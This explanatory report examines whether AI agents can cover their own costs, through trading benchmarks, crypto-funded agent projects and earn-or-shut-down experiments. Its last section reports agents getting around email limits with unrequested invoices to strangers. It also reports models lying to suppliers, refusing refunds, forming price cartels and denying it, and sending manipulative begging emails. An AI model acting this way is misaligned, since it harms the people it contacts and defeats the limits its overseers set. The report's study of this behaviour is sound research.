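Only the agent's return above the market counts, because the sponsor could have earned the market's return from an index fund without paying for an agent. To cover its costs, an agent with $10,000 would have to beat the market by 36.5 percentage points, and one with $1 million by less than 0.4. An agent can start trading with very little money, but it probably can't support itself on the returns.

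An agent that owned its capital outright could survive without any trading skill. If the market returned 7% a year, about $52,000 in an index fund would cover the $3,650 a year. But that income would come from capital the agent had been given, and its trading would contribute nothing.

Ten dollars a day is realistic for some agents. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, gave several models the same 416 trading situations. The full set cost $8.25 to run with Qwen3.7-plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. At those rates, $10 buys about 500 decisions from Qwen or 20 from Claude. The researchers found no measurable difference in the quality of the decisions.

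### Why beating the market is hard

All investors together own the whole market, so before fees their average return is the market's return. If one of them earns $3,650 more than that, the others together must earn $3,650 less. In an article published by the broker Interactive Brokers, a trader describes first asking who is losing money on the other side of a trade, and why they will keep doing it. Sometimes there is a good answer, such as that a fund's rules may force it to sell a stock at a bad time. An agent that has only read the same news as everyone else doesn't have such an answer.

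Profitable strategies also tend to stop working once other traders discover them. If a stock reliably rose on Tuesdays, people would buy it on Monday, and the price would rise before Tuesday. Agents may be especially prone to this problem, since many run on the same few models. In one trial that Barton and colleagues describe, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same crypto token within an hour.

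Even copying a successful trader can lose money. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) built a bot that copied profitable accounts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The bot made 20 purchases of about $1 each and lost $3.04 overall. In 13 of the purchases it paid more than the account it was copying, possibly because that account had already taken the cheapest offers. A simulated version made $44.18 over a somewhat longer period, but it gained $56.07 from one event and would have lost money without it.

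A trading strategy can fail with too much money as well as too little. Buying $500 of a small company's stock barely affects the price, but buying $5 million drives up the price the agent pays. A sponsor therefore can't always rescue a weak strategy by adding capital.

### Tests with real money

The best-known test is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Its first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each received $10,000 to trade contracts that track cryptocurrency prices. They could borrow to make their bets up to 20 times larger, and at that limit a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the stake. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as testing whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance.

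In the Alpha Arena trading tournament, Qwen gained 22% and DeepSeek gained 5%, while GPT-5, Gemini, Claude and Grok all lost heavily. The final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* add up to about $42,300, so the group lost roughly 30% of its initial $60,000. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives different figures for the four losers but the same two winners. It also notes that the season had no Bitcoin benchmark, so we can't tell whether Qwen did better than someone who simply held Bitcoin.

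Qwen's gain could easily have been luck. In *Zero alpha* (2025), the blogger magnusross simulated traders who bought and sold at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. Midway through the season, the best models had more than doubled their money, but about 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model. At that rate, at least one of six independent random traders would match it almost half the time. By the end, no model stood out from the random traders.

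The next season, 1.5, started in late November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models each traded $10,000 in each of four contests, using crypto tokens that track US technology stocks. Together they lost about a third of the $320,000, and only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 35% in a contest where it could see how its rivals were doing. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, the previous winner, made 1,418 under the same instructions.

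Sina reported on 27 November 2026 that Season 2 of Alpha Arena had not started, so the contest's latest results are a year old and come from models that are now several generations old. But other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle counted 11 such arenas, and the median model made money in only two of them, according to ThinkAdvisor. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" without a sophisticated harness and data platform.

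In a much larger trial in February and March 2026, users funded 3,505 agents with real cryptocurrency, and the agents traded 12 crypto tokens for 21 days. Barton and colleagues, whose laboratory built the system, report that 16.2% of the agents finished in profit. Users withdrew 92% of what they had put in. The system charged 2.3% on every swap, so a token's price had to rise by about 4.8% for an agent to break even after buying and selling it.

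The operator did better than most of the agents. The protocol's share of the fee was 2% of trading volume, or roughly $400,000 on about $20 million of trading. A company can therefore have a good reason to offer trading agents even if most of them lose money.

The same laboratory then ran a second group of agents from June to August, mostly with simulated money at live prices. In a week in August, 15% of the active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. Over the first seven weeks the agents lost about $217,000, and they would still have lost $148,000 without trading fees.

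Some of the losses came from poor risk control. The typical agent borrowed to make its positions five times larger, in both calm and volatile markets. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically selling after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average position by 0.39 percentage points. A better harness would have reduced the losses, but none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the agents profitable.

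### Telling skill from luck

A few weeks of trading can't establish whether an agent is skilled. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, instead had six small and mid-sized models trade 56 large US stocks in 91 runs on historical data from 2020, 2022 and 2026. Each agent saw only news published before its decision. Wang then separated out the part of each agent's return that came from the market and from broad investment styles, such as favouring growth stocks. The remainder, which investors call alpha, is the part that might reflect skill.

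Between January and November 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while an index fund returned 12.1%. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The models' decisions were about as good as picking random stocks from the same industries. A simple rule that bought rising stocks, without using a language model, earned 19% in the same period.

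Chance had a large effect on individual results. Two runs of the same model in the same period differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. With one year of data, the standard error of an agent's alpha was typically 7.2 percentage points. If 100 sponsors each ran an agent like ours, with $36,500 but no skill, and results varied that much, about eight of the agents would beat the market by at least 10 points in a given year and seem to have paid for themselves. An agent that really was 10 points better than the market would need about two years of trading before its record was likely to look statistically significant.

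This makes the more encouraging results hard to interpret. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that ten models, each starting with $100,000, traded currencies and a few other assets at live prices for six weeks. The best gained 9.9% and the worst lost 15.1%. If a model costs $10 a day to run, the best one's gain would have covered its six-week cost of $420 more than 20 times over. But in a group of ten traders betting with borrowed money, one can easily gain 10% in six weeks by chance.

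*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated account that returned 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an index fund. The account also had a larger fall along the way than the fund did, and it ran on fixed fallback rules, so its return is weak evidence about the language models in the system. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several models and found no statistically significant return beyond what the types of stock would explain.

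Wang did not test the strongest models, which might do better. Public tests may also miss profitable agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on a personal blog that no AI trading bot had yet shown a lasting edge, but that if one did, outsiders wouldn't hear about it for a while. A sponsor with a profitable agent has a strong reason to keep it secret, because publicity would attract competitors.

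### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. These markets might suit language models better than stocks do, since many of the questions are about news. However, stocks generally rise over time, while prediction markets offer no similar gain to traders who simply hold. The winners' money comes from the losers, so an agent without an edge should lose, on average, whatever it pays in costs.

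*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost money, with returns between −16.0% and −30.8%. For the last month they also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they lost only 1.1% on average. It may have helped that they could choose from all of Polymarket's questions but only 29 series on Kalshi. However, one model avoided a loss on Polymarket by never trading. Doing more research did not lead to better returns.

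AI forecasting has improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Current models might therefore lose less than the ones on Kalshi did. But matching the professionals isn't enough to make a profit. If a contract costs 70 cents and an agent correctly concludes that the event has a 70% chance, it has nothing to gain by trading. To profit, it has to identify contracts whose prices are wrong by more than the cost of the trade.

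Some automated traders on Polymarket probably make money. Among accounts that Jia and Sun selected for recent profits and activity, they found a group of 107 with a median of 1,076 trades a day, or one every 80 seconds around the clock. Programs almost certainly run these accounts, but because of how the accounts were selected, we can't use them to judge how most bots perform. Across all 1.54 million accounts that traded in 2026 up to mid-October, about 69% lost money, and the top 1% took 89% of the gains.

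Some trading profits depend more on speed than judgement. If "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 49 cents on a prediction market, a trader who buys both pays 97 cents and is sure to receive $1. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from this and similar mispricings on Polymarket, including about $2 million by one account. The opportunity disappears as soon as someone takes it, so a fast, simple program has an advantage over a language model that takes time to reason before trading.

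An agent could also make money by posting offers and waiting for others to accept them. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) covers about a day of Polymarket's five-minute bets on Bitcoin's price, during which accounts made around nine trades a second. Accounts that persistently posted offers made $45,300, while retail accounts lost $66,700. The study doesn't identify which accounts were bots, but few people could keep up with that pace by hand.

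### High-frequency trading firms

Trading programs earned large profits long before language models existed. High-frequency trading firms use software that continually posts and cancels offers on stock exchanges, often within a fraction of a millisecond. Staff design the strategies and set the limits, but nobody approves individual trades. When one of these firms, Virtu Financial, filed to go public in 2014, it disclosed that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days.

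Such a firm makes a tiny average profit on each trade and repeats it millions of times. It also pays for fast connections, data and servers close to the exchange, which an agent with $36,500 couldn't afford, so the firm's success doesn't suggest that a small independent agent could do the same.

Trading firms have kept control of their programs, which they monitor and can halt, because mistakes can be ruinous. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the market, and the company lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

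These programs have operated with more autonomy than most of today's AI agents and have earned far more than they cost, but their owners still collect the profits. Decades of profitable, largely automatic trading have not given firms a reason to change this, because a program trades just as well without any claim to its earnings. The precedent doesn't rule out self-owning traders, since older trading programs couldn't rent a server or open an account on their own, and a language model might be able to.

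## What became of agents funded by cryptocurrency?

A trading agent needs capital before it can earn anything, and since late 2024 many projects have raised money by selling a crypto token linked to an agent. Such an agent can get money from customers who pay for a service, speculators who buy its token hoping to resell it for more, and people who give it money because they find it novel or funny. Only income from services would show that an agent can support itself by working, so for each project we need to know where the money came from, who held the keys to it, and what happened when the excitement faded.

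### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey started as an art project. Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes how Ayrey trained an open Llama model on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus and let it post on X. In October 2024, a user of Pump.fun, a site for launching crypto tokens, created a meme coin called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* traces the name to one of the chatbot's posts. Traders promoted the coin, and Truth Terminal's share was soon worth more than $1 million.

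The chatbot Truth Terminal got its money from gifts, not from selling anything. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. CryptoRank reports that by early 2025 it had also received more than 500 kinds of meme coin, worth $43 million on paper. Many of the donors probably wanted publicity. Someone who issues a billion coins can give away a million of them at almost no cost, and the attention may raise the price of the rest. Truth Terminal couldn't have sold the coins for close to $43 million, because selling that many would have crashed their prices.

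Ayrey held the keys to Truth Terminal's wallet and said in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* that the wallet would eventually go to a trust or similar legal entity. He then set up a foundation to manage the wallet's assets and the chatbot's intellectual property, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). In January 2025, Ayrey and a financial committee sold some of the chatbot's Fartcoin, a meme coin, to an anonymous buyer who agreed not to resell it in a way that would affect the price. They used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT, another meme coin. The foundation can also hire staff and buy computer chips. So far people have decided what to do with Truth Terminal's money, though Ayrey calls the foundation a short-term arrangement and eventually wants the chatbot to be autonomous.

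Ayrey has also influenced what the chatbot says. He maintains that Truth Terminal wrote all its own posts, but told Agnew that the process involves generating several possible continuations and choosing which to pursue.

GOAT's total value peaked at $1.3 billion in November 2024 and had fallen to $510 million by 19 December, according to Fortune (2024). CoinGecko now lists it at about $14 million, 99% below the peak. Even so, the early gifts were easily enough to pay for computing. At the rate in Anthropic's coding example, Andreessen's $50,000 alone would keep an agent working nonstop for about eight years.

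### ai16z and ElizaOS

The founders of ai16z presented it as an AI investor. Its name was a play on a16z, the nickname of Andreessen's venture capital firm. The project issued a crypto token, also called ai16z, on 24 October 2024, and its main agent was supposed to trade with the money raised. Founder Shaw Walters and other developers also released the agent's software, now called ElizaOS, for anyone to use.

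*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) found that the ai16z token reached a total value of $2.72 billion on 9 January 2025. The treasury, the pool of assets that the agent was supposed to invest, never exceeded $23 million, so buyers valued the token at about 118 times the treasury's highest value. The same ratio is below 1 for established projects in decentralised finance. Some of the treasury was held in ai16z tokens, so part of the treasury's value depended on the speculation in the token that it was supposed to justify.

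Yu and colleagues couldn't verify that the agent traded autonomously. Its wallet was public, but, as with x402 payments, the blockchain doesn't show whether an AI agent was responsible. The ElizaOS team told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* reports that Gorka Pikabea, a buyer of the crypto token, filed a proposed class action in New York on 20 April 2026 on behalf of everyone who had bought it since its launch. According to Coinlive, the complaint alleges that people operated the supposedly autonomous agent by hand and that it generated no revenue. ElizaOS (2026) reported in a community update that one of its main developers called the suit meritless and said the team's code proved it had built what it promised. The two sides settled, so the allegations remain unproven.

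In August 2026 Walters declared the crypto token "dead". The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that the project's foundation is closing and that the team spent its remaining treasury and other available funds on the settlement. So people decided to use money raised for an autonomous investor to settle a lawsuit. Walters plans to keep working on the open-source software but won't launch another crypto token for it.

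The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the value of ai16z at about $305,000 that month, roughly 0.01% of its peak. This may exaggerate the fall, because the project had moved holders to a successor called ELIZAOS. But the crypto tokens of 11 agent projects that Yu and colleagues tracked also fell, by an average of 93% from their peaks, while SOL, the main currency of the blockchain they ran on, fell by at most 54% over the study period.

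### Virtuals Protocol and Spore.fun

Virtuals Protocol turned this way of raising money into a service. A developer registers an agent there and issues a crypto token for it. A program sells the token at a price that rises with each purchase, and once buyers have put in enough money, people can trade it on an ordinary crypto exchange.

Virtuals is especially informative because its agents also sell services to customers and to each other. *Virtuals Got Robinhood's Traffic and Kept Almost None of It* gives totals from the company's dashboard. Developers have launched more than 45,000 agents and raised about $40 million, and people have traded $15.24 billion of the agents' crypto tokens. The agents have earned about $4.5 million from 2.5 million jobs, or less than $2 per job. On average, each agent raised about $890 from speculators and earned about $100 from services.

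The $479 million "agent GDP" reported for Virtuals is more than 100 times its agents' service income, and BlockEden.xyz (2026) concludes that it is probably inflated. One possible reason is that teams pay their own agents to make them look busy. Defenders of Virtuals point instead to the $39.5 million that the company had collected in fees, because real users paid them. But many of those users may have been speculators, since Virtuals also charges fees when people launch and trade crypto tokens. DefiLlama's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* shows $19.5 million in fees for the first quarter of 2025, more than four times what the agents have ever earned from services. By the third quarter, after the boom had ended, fees had fallen to $7 million.

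Some of these agents managed very little money. Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, had a crypto token worth $22.7 million at its peak on 21 May 2025, but Yu and colleagues found that it never managed more than $2,244. Each agent on Virtuals has its own wallet address, but the developer decides which tools it can use. The Virtuals team told the researchers that most agents had only basic connections to other software and that few could carry out advanced actions.

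Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024, had agents breed and compete. Its agents used ElizaOS, and each issued a crypto token to pay for its server. An agent that made enough money could create offspring with slightly different traits, while an agent that failed was supposed to delete itself. This design favours agents whose tokens people want to trade. An agent that told good jokes could leave more descendants than one that did useful work, because the jokes would attract more speculators.

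### The Automaton

Conway Research's Automaton, released in February 2026, is supposed to pay its own running costs from what it earns. The project's public description, *Automaton*, allows agents to survive only through "honest work that others voluntarily pay for" and forbids spam and scams.

To start one, a person known as the creator runs the program, names the agent and writes its first instructions. The program generates a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to sign up for Conway Cloud, a service that rents computers and access to AI models in exchange for stablecoins. Nobody has to open an account in a person's name. The agent then runs in the usual loop, except that the harness tells it its balance on every turn. Between turns, a scheduler continues to check the balance. As the money runs down, the software moves the agent through four states:

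| State | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model and wakes often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Uses as little inference as possible and looks for any source of revenue |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

An automaton can last much longer by switching to a cheaper model. Suppose it has $20 and costs $0.705 an hour to run, as in Anthropic's coding example. Without switching, it would last about 28 hours. Switching at a balance of $5 to a model that costs a tenth as much would extend that to about 92 hours.

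The extra time is useful only if the cheaper model can find a customer, which was hard even for the strongest models in Andon Labs' trial. The agent also has to rely on a weaker model just when it most needs revenue. It might do better to spend its last $5 on seven hours with the best model, particularly if it had a promising job to finish, but a fixed rule based on the balance doesn't take that into account.

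A successful automaton can rent another machine, fund a new wallet and start a "child" with its own instructions. It can also rewrite most of its code, but the core rules are protected and the creator can audit every change.

The creator usually has to supply the starting money, and the software includes a command for adding more. The program generates the keys itself, but whoever controls the machine can probably copy them or turn the agent off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval but doesn't make it independent, because an operator can still shut down the servers or models it uses. An automaton on Conway Cloud also depends on Conway, which is the weakness of Level 2 on Qu and colleagues' ladder.

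COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis that links the project to the gradual disempowerment of humans, says the Automaton "doesn't need you". This fairly describes what Conway Research wants to build, but in practice an automaton needs someone to rent it a computer and, unless its earnings can replace its creator's money, someone to fund it.

The project attracted a lot of attention from developers. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* recorded 4,524 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, on the original code repository about three months after it was created. But the project's description gives no figures for what automatons have earned. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues still saw only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods. One of their more encouraging examples was an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in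 a week. That is about 10 cents per post, barely enough to pay for a model to write 4,000 tokens at the price in Anthropic's example.

Conway can earn money by renting computers to automatons even if the automatons are unprofitable. A creator who deposits $5 is a paying customer of Conway, whether or not the automaton ever finds customers. The project's founder has reported buying more servers to meet demand from automatons.

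### Imitators and a published log

Other companies have copied the idea of agents that must pay to keep running. *Autonomous AI Agents*, a promotional page for the platform build or die, advertises agents that each have a small virtual computer, a wallet, a browser and an email address. The owner writes a goal and pays a deposit, from which the platform deducts the cost of inference. A $5 sign-up bonus covers the deposit for a first agent. If an agent runs out of money, its owner has 24 hours to add more before it shuts down.

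According to the page, agents can earn money by selling services through x402, and those that earn more than they spend keep themselves running. This is marketing, and the page doesn't say how many have managed it. It lists a typical cost of $3 to $15 a month for a lightly used agent on the cheapest plan. One of the agents shown there sells memes for 1 cent each, so at those costs it would have to sell about 300 to 1,500 a month to break even. Measured usage of agent services elsewhere averaged only 78 cents a month, the equivalent of 78 memes.

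Some agents also publish their accounts. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, an agent called samiopenlife reports using $30 of inference a day. Its only income was $50 for building a bot for a client in the second week, which covered 40 hours of operation. According to the log, one blogging site banned the agent and another suspended it, both without giving a reason, and a marketplace for agents rejected all of its bids. The log ends by asking readers to buy a $5 set of essays, of which the agent would have to sell six a day to cover its costs.

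Nobody has audited this log, and a person may have written some of it, so it is only an illustration, though a plausible one. An unnamed sponsor evidently paid the other $2,320. The essays would appeal mainly to people who find it interesting that an AI agent wrote them. Such sales are partly gifts prompted by novelty, which will bring in less money as more agents make the same appeal.

### Who has paid for the computing?

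These projects rarely publish their computing bills, so the best guide is how much money each source provided. On Virtuals, developers raised $40 million from speculators, roughly nine times the $4.5 million their agents earned from services. At the rate in Anthropic's coding example, the speculators' money would pay for about 6,500 agents to work nonstop for a year, and the service income would pay for about 730. The ai16z treasury also came from sales of a crypto token.

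Truth Terminal relied on gifts, but most of them were meme coins that had value only because speculators were buying them. Counting these gifts, speculation has probably paid for most of the computing used by agents with a crypto token. Agents without a token, such as automatons and the agents on build or die, have had to start with money from their creators or hosts. That money is sponsorship rather than income, as it is for nearly every other agent.

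Developers raised about 26 cents for every $100 of trading in agents' crypto tokens on Virtuals. The rest mostly passed between traders, and developers may have spent much of their share on salaries or kept it. Trading volume is therefore a poor indicator of how much computing an agent can afford.

### Why speculation rewards the appearance of autonomy

Speculators care about what the next buyer will believe, so if buyers are excited by autonomous AI, a developer can profit from an agent that only looks autonomous. Real autonomy may even be a disadvantage, because most trading agents lose money when left alone, and a person who secretly placed the trades might produce a better record. A customer who pays for a weather forecast, by contrast, doesn't care whether a person or a program wrote it, as long as it is accurate.

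Buyers can't easily tell whether an agent trades on its own. Yu and colleagues examined ten projects closely and found only three that actively traded with pooled money. They couldn't confirm that any of the three did so without human help, and most buyers have much less time and expertise than these researchers.

Owners of a crypto token don't have much reason to check, either, because they may not benefit if the agent does well. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries of 11 agent projects were up a combined $34.3 million, while the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens were down a combined $191.7 million. Yu and colleagues found no reliable way for a treasury's gains to reach the holders. The tokens also tended to peak within a few weeks of one another, which suggests that prices depended more on shared enthusiasm than on what any particular agent did. The most successful 1% of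 profitable wallets took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion.

A developer can also get paid before anyone knows whether the agent works. Suppose it costs $300 to launch an agent on Virtuals with a good story and another $2,000 to give it a useful service. At the average figures, the launch would bring in $890 and the service $100. The developer would make $590 from the launch alone and lose $1,900 by adding the service. These costs are invented, and a few successful launches probably account for much of the average, so most developers would make less. But developers still have an incentive to launch many agents and see which tokens become popular. ElizaOS offered a "Token Launcher" agent that would issue meme coins and create viral campaigns for them, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025).

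A more favourable view is that speculators acted as early investors. They paid for experiments that banks and venture capitalists might have rejected, and some of the software is still useful. ElizaOS has more than 90 plugins, and people can use it without owning a crypto token. Yu and colleagues regard the problems as signs of an immature market. They suggest that projects could publish signed records linking each decision to a trade, or use secure hardware that proves which program made it.

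These measures would make autonomy harder to fake, and agreements to share profits would give token holders a better reason to care about an agent's results. But neither would bring in customers, and an agent without customers would run out of money once people stopped buying its crypto token, even if everyone knew it was fully autonomous.

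## How do agents behave when told to earn or shut down?

An agent that runs short of money can look for better customers, but it can also pester strangers or lie to suppliers. Its sponsor then faces complaints, blocked accounts and lost trust, none of which are included in the break-even condition. If agents often behave badly when they need money, fewer sponsors will want agents that support themselves.

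### Seven agents told to make money

In a trial published on 5 September 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 in a real bank account, unrestricted use of a computer, an email address and a way to take card payments. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The agents had 72 hours.

The agents earned nothing from customers. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100, used about $2,800 of inference, sent 2,797 emails, and billed strangers for $12,431.

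Nearly all of that billing came from Qwen 3.8, which offered to audit the code of public software projects. It emailed free reports to project owners until it reached its email provider's limit, then paid for another service and sent 113 more before that service blocked it. It then sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, for audits that nobody had ordered. The payment company Stripe emailed the invoices, so Qwen's email limits didn't apply. Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided it was "a legitimate sales action".

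Grok sold résumé rewriting. It collected hundreds of job seekers' email addresses from the forum Hacker News, and one job seeker complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Grok also switched to invoices when it reached its email limit, though for only $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after recipients complained, and voided every invoice. It could do this because it controlled the agents' accounts, and nobody would have that control over a self-owning agent.

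Both agents treated a limit as an obstacle to get around. This is a problem for sponsors who want to give agents discretion within limits, because a cap on emails achieves little if the agent can reach the same people by sending them invoices.

The other agents whose conduct Bottleneck Labs describes in detail did less harm. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to fix web pages, sent 20 sales messages and got no replies, then tried to attract attention in other ways. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

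Sending unwanted invoices might make sense for an agent whose only goal is to make money. Qwen's invoices averaged $247, so one mistaken payment of that size would have earned it more than all seven agents made from customers. Sending them cost Qwen almost nothing, and the annoyance fell on other people.

But the trial doesn't show that the instruction to make money caused the misconduct, because Bottleneck Labs didn't also run the same models on the same computers with a control prompt, such as an instruction to make money while contacting only people who had asked to hear from them. Each model also ran only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. The prompt put the agents under pressure to earn but didn't threaten them with shutdown, so the trial didn't test how they behave under pressure to survive.

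### A simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench 2 adds a penalty for running out of money. In the simulation, a model gets $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one year. It finds wholesalers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. In the prompt, Andon Labs tells the model it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

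Vending-Bench Arena puts several models' vending machines at the same location and lets the models email each other. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt also included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances for solo runs as of 24 September, before the release of the models that ran the online businesses in MMM-Bench. It also describes how the models behaved:

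| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

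In four Arena games between the three newest of these models, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. A solo year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in inference, so the model would easily meet the break-even condition if real customers came as reliably as simulated ones.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the false price, which cut the cost of a soda by about a quarter.

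### Price-fixing

Claude models have colluded in these simulations since at least February 2026, when Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in June, Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena games. Early in one run, it rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival, reasoning that this could pass as "market stabilization". In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

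The cartels were often unstable. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a July game in which three models each paid $1.50 per drink. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Breaking an agreement this way is profitable because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest machine. If three sellers split 300 sales equally at $2.15, each makes $65, while a seller who takes all 300 sales at $2.14 makes $192.

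Opus 5 was one of the victims, and its water sales fell to zero overnight. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how Opus then matched the $2.14 price, and Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus. Management gave every complaint the same reply, that it might or might not act, and never intervened.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, the third model, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later made similar proposals. Across six games, it refunded customers a total of $8.54.

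Some of this behaviour probably reflects the rules of the simulation. A real business that never pays refunds loses customers and gets into disputes with card companies. But a model judged only on its balance after one year has no reason to protect its reputation beyond the last day, and these models had learned that complaints to management had no effect. Some of them also wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, so they may have expected to harm nobody.

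The results still give sponsors reason to worry, because more conventional tests can miss this behaviour. TechFeed points out that Anthropic had reported a lower rate of deception for Opus 5 than for its other recent models. Both findings could be correct if Opus 5 is mostly honest in ordinary audits but less honest when competing for money. Qwen's invoices went to real people, and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.

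### Emails from agents that need money

Agents outside laboratories have also emailed strangers to ask for money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Futurism received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands. Many offered to write articles for a fee. One agent, which called itself Yun and had a profile picture that appeared to show a child, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. It said that every action drained its budget, which made looking for work "a survival mechanic for me".

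Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, received at least 30 emails from AI agents over several days. Some agents asked to talk about AI consciousness, while others asked for paid work so that they could keep running. Cameron Berg, an AI alignment researcher, called one agent's email manipulative. The agent had suggested that it was an open question in Berg's field whether a welfare researcher would pay an agent for honest work.

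Kaixin Tang, who claims to have founded iLands, replied that the company had found no instruction from the platform or any person to send the emails. Even if this is true, iLands had given the agents budgets that ran down as they acted and email accounts for contacting strangers, so it didn't need to tell them to beg. After the complaints, iLands added an unsubscribe option and began reviewing its limits on how often agents could contact people.

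We can't tell from the emails whether an agent fears being shut down. Yun may have accurately described how the platform works, but a language model that needs money can also produce an emotional appeal because such appeals tend to persuade people. Yun did show some restraint. It reported that it hadn't pitched to one publication because that publication had a policy against AI-written submissions.

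### When running out has no consequences

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, varied talk of survival and the actual consequences of running out separately, to find out which one agents respond to. Their simulation had 24 separate worlds, half using GPT models and half using DeepSeek. Each world had six agents and was meant to last 25 days.

Every agent began with 38 units of energy and could earn more by solving cybersecurity problems. Three problems were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could also give each other energy. Each agent's balance changed every day as follows:

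$$\text{new energy} = \text{old energy} - 3 - 0.08 \times \text{model calls} + \text{rewards} + \text{net transfers}$$

An agent stopped permanently when its energy reached zero, which would happen on day 13 if it did nothing. In most of the worlds, the agents elected a leader who decided which of them could work on the problems.

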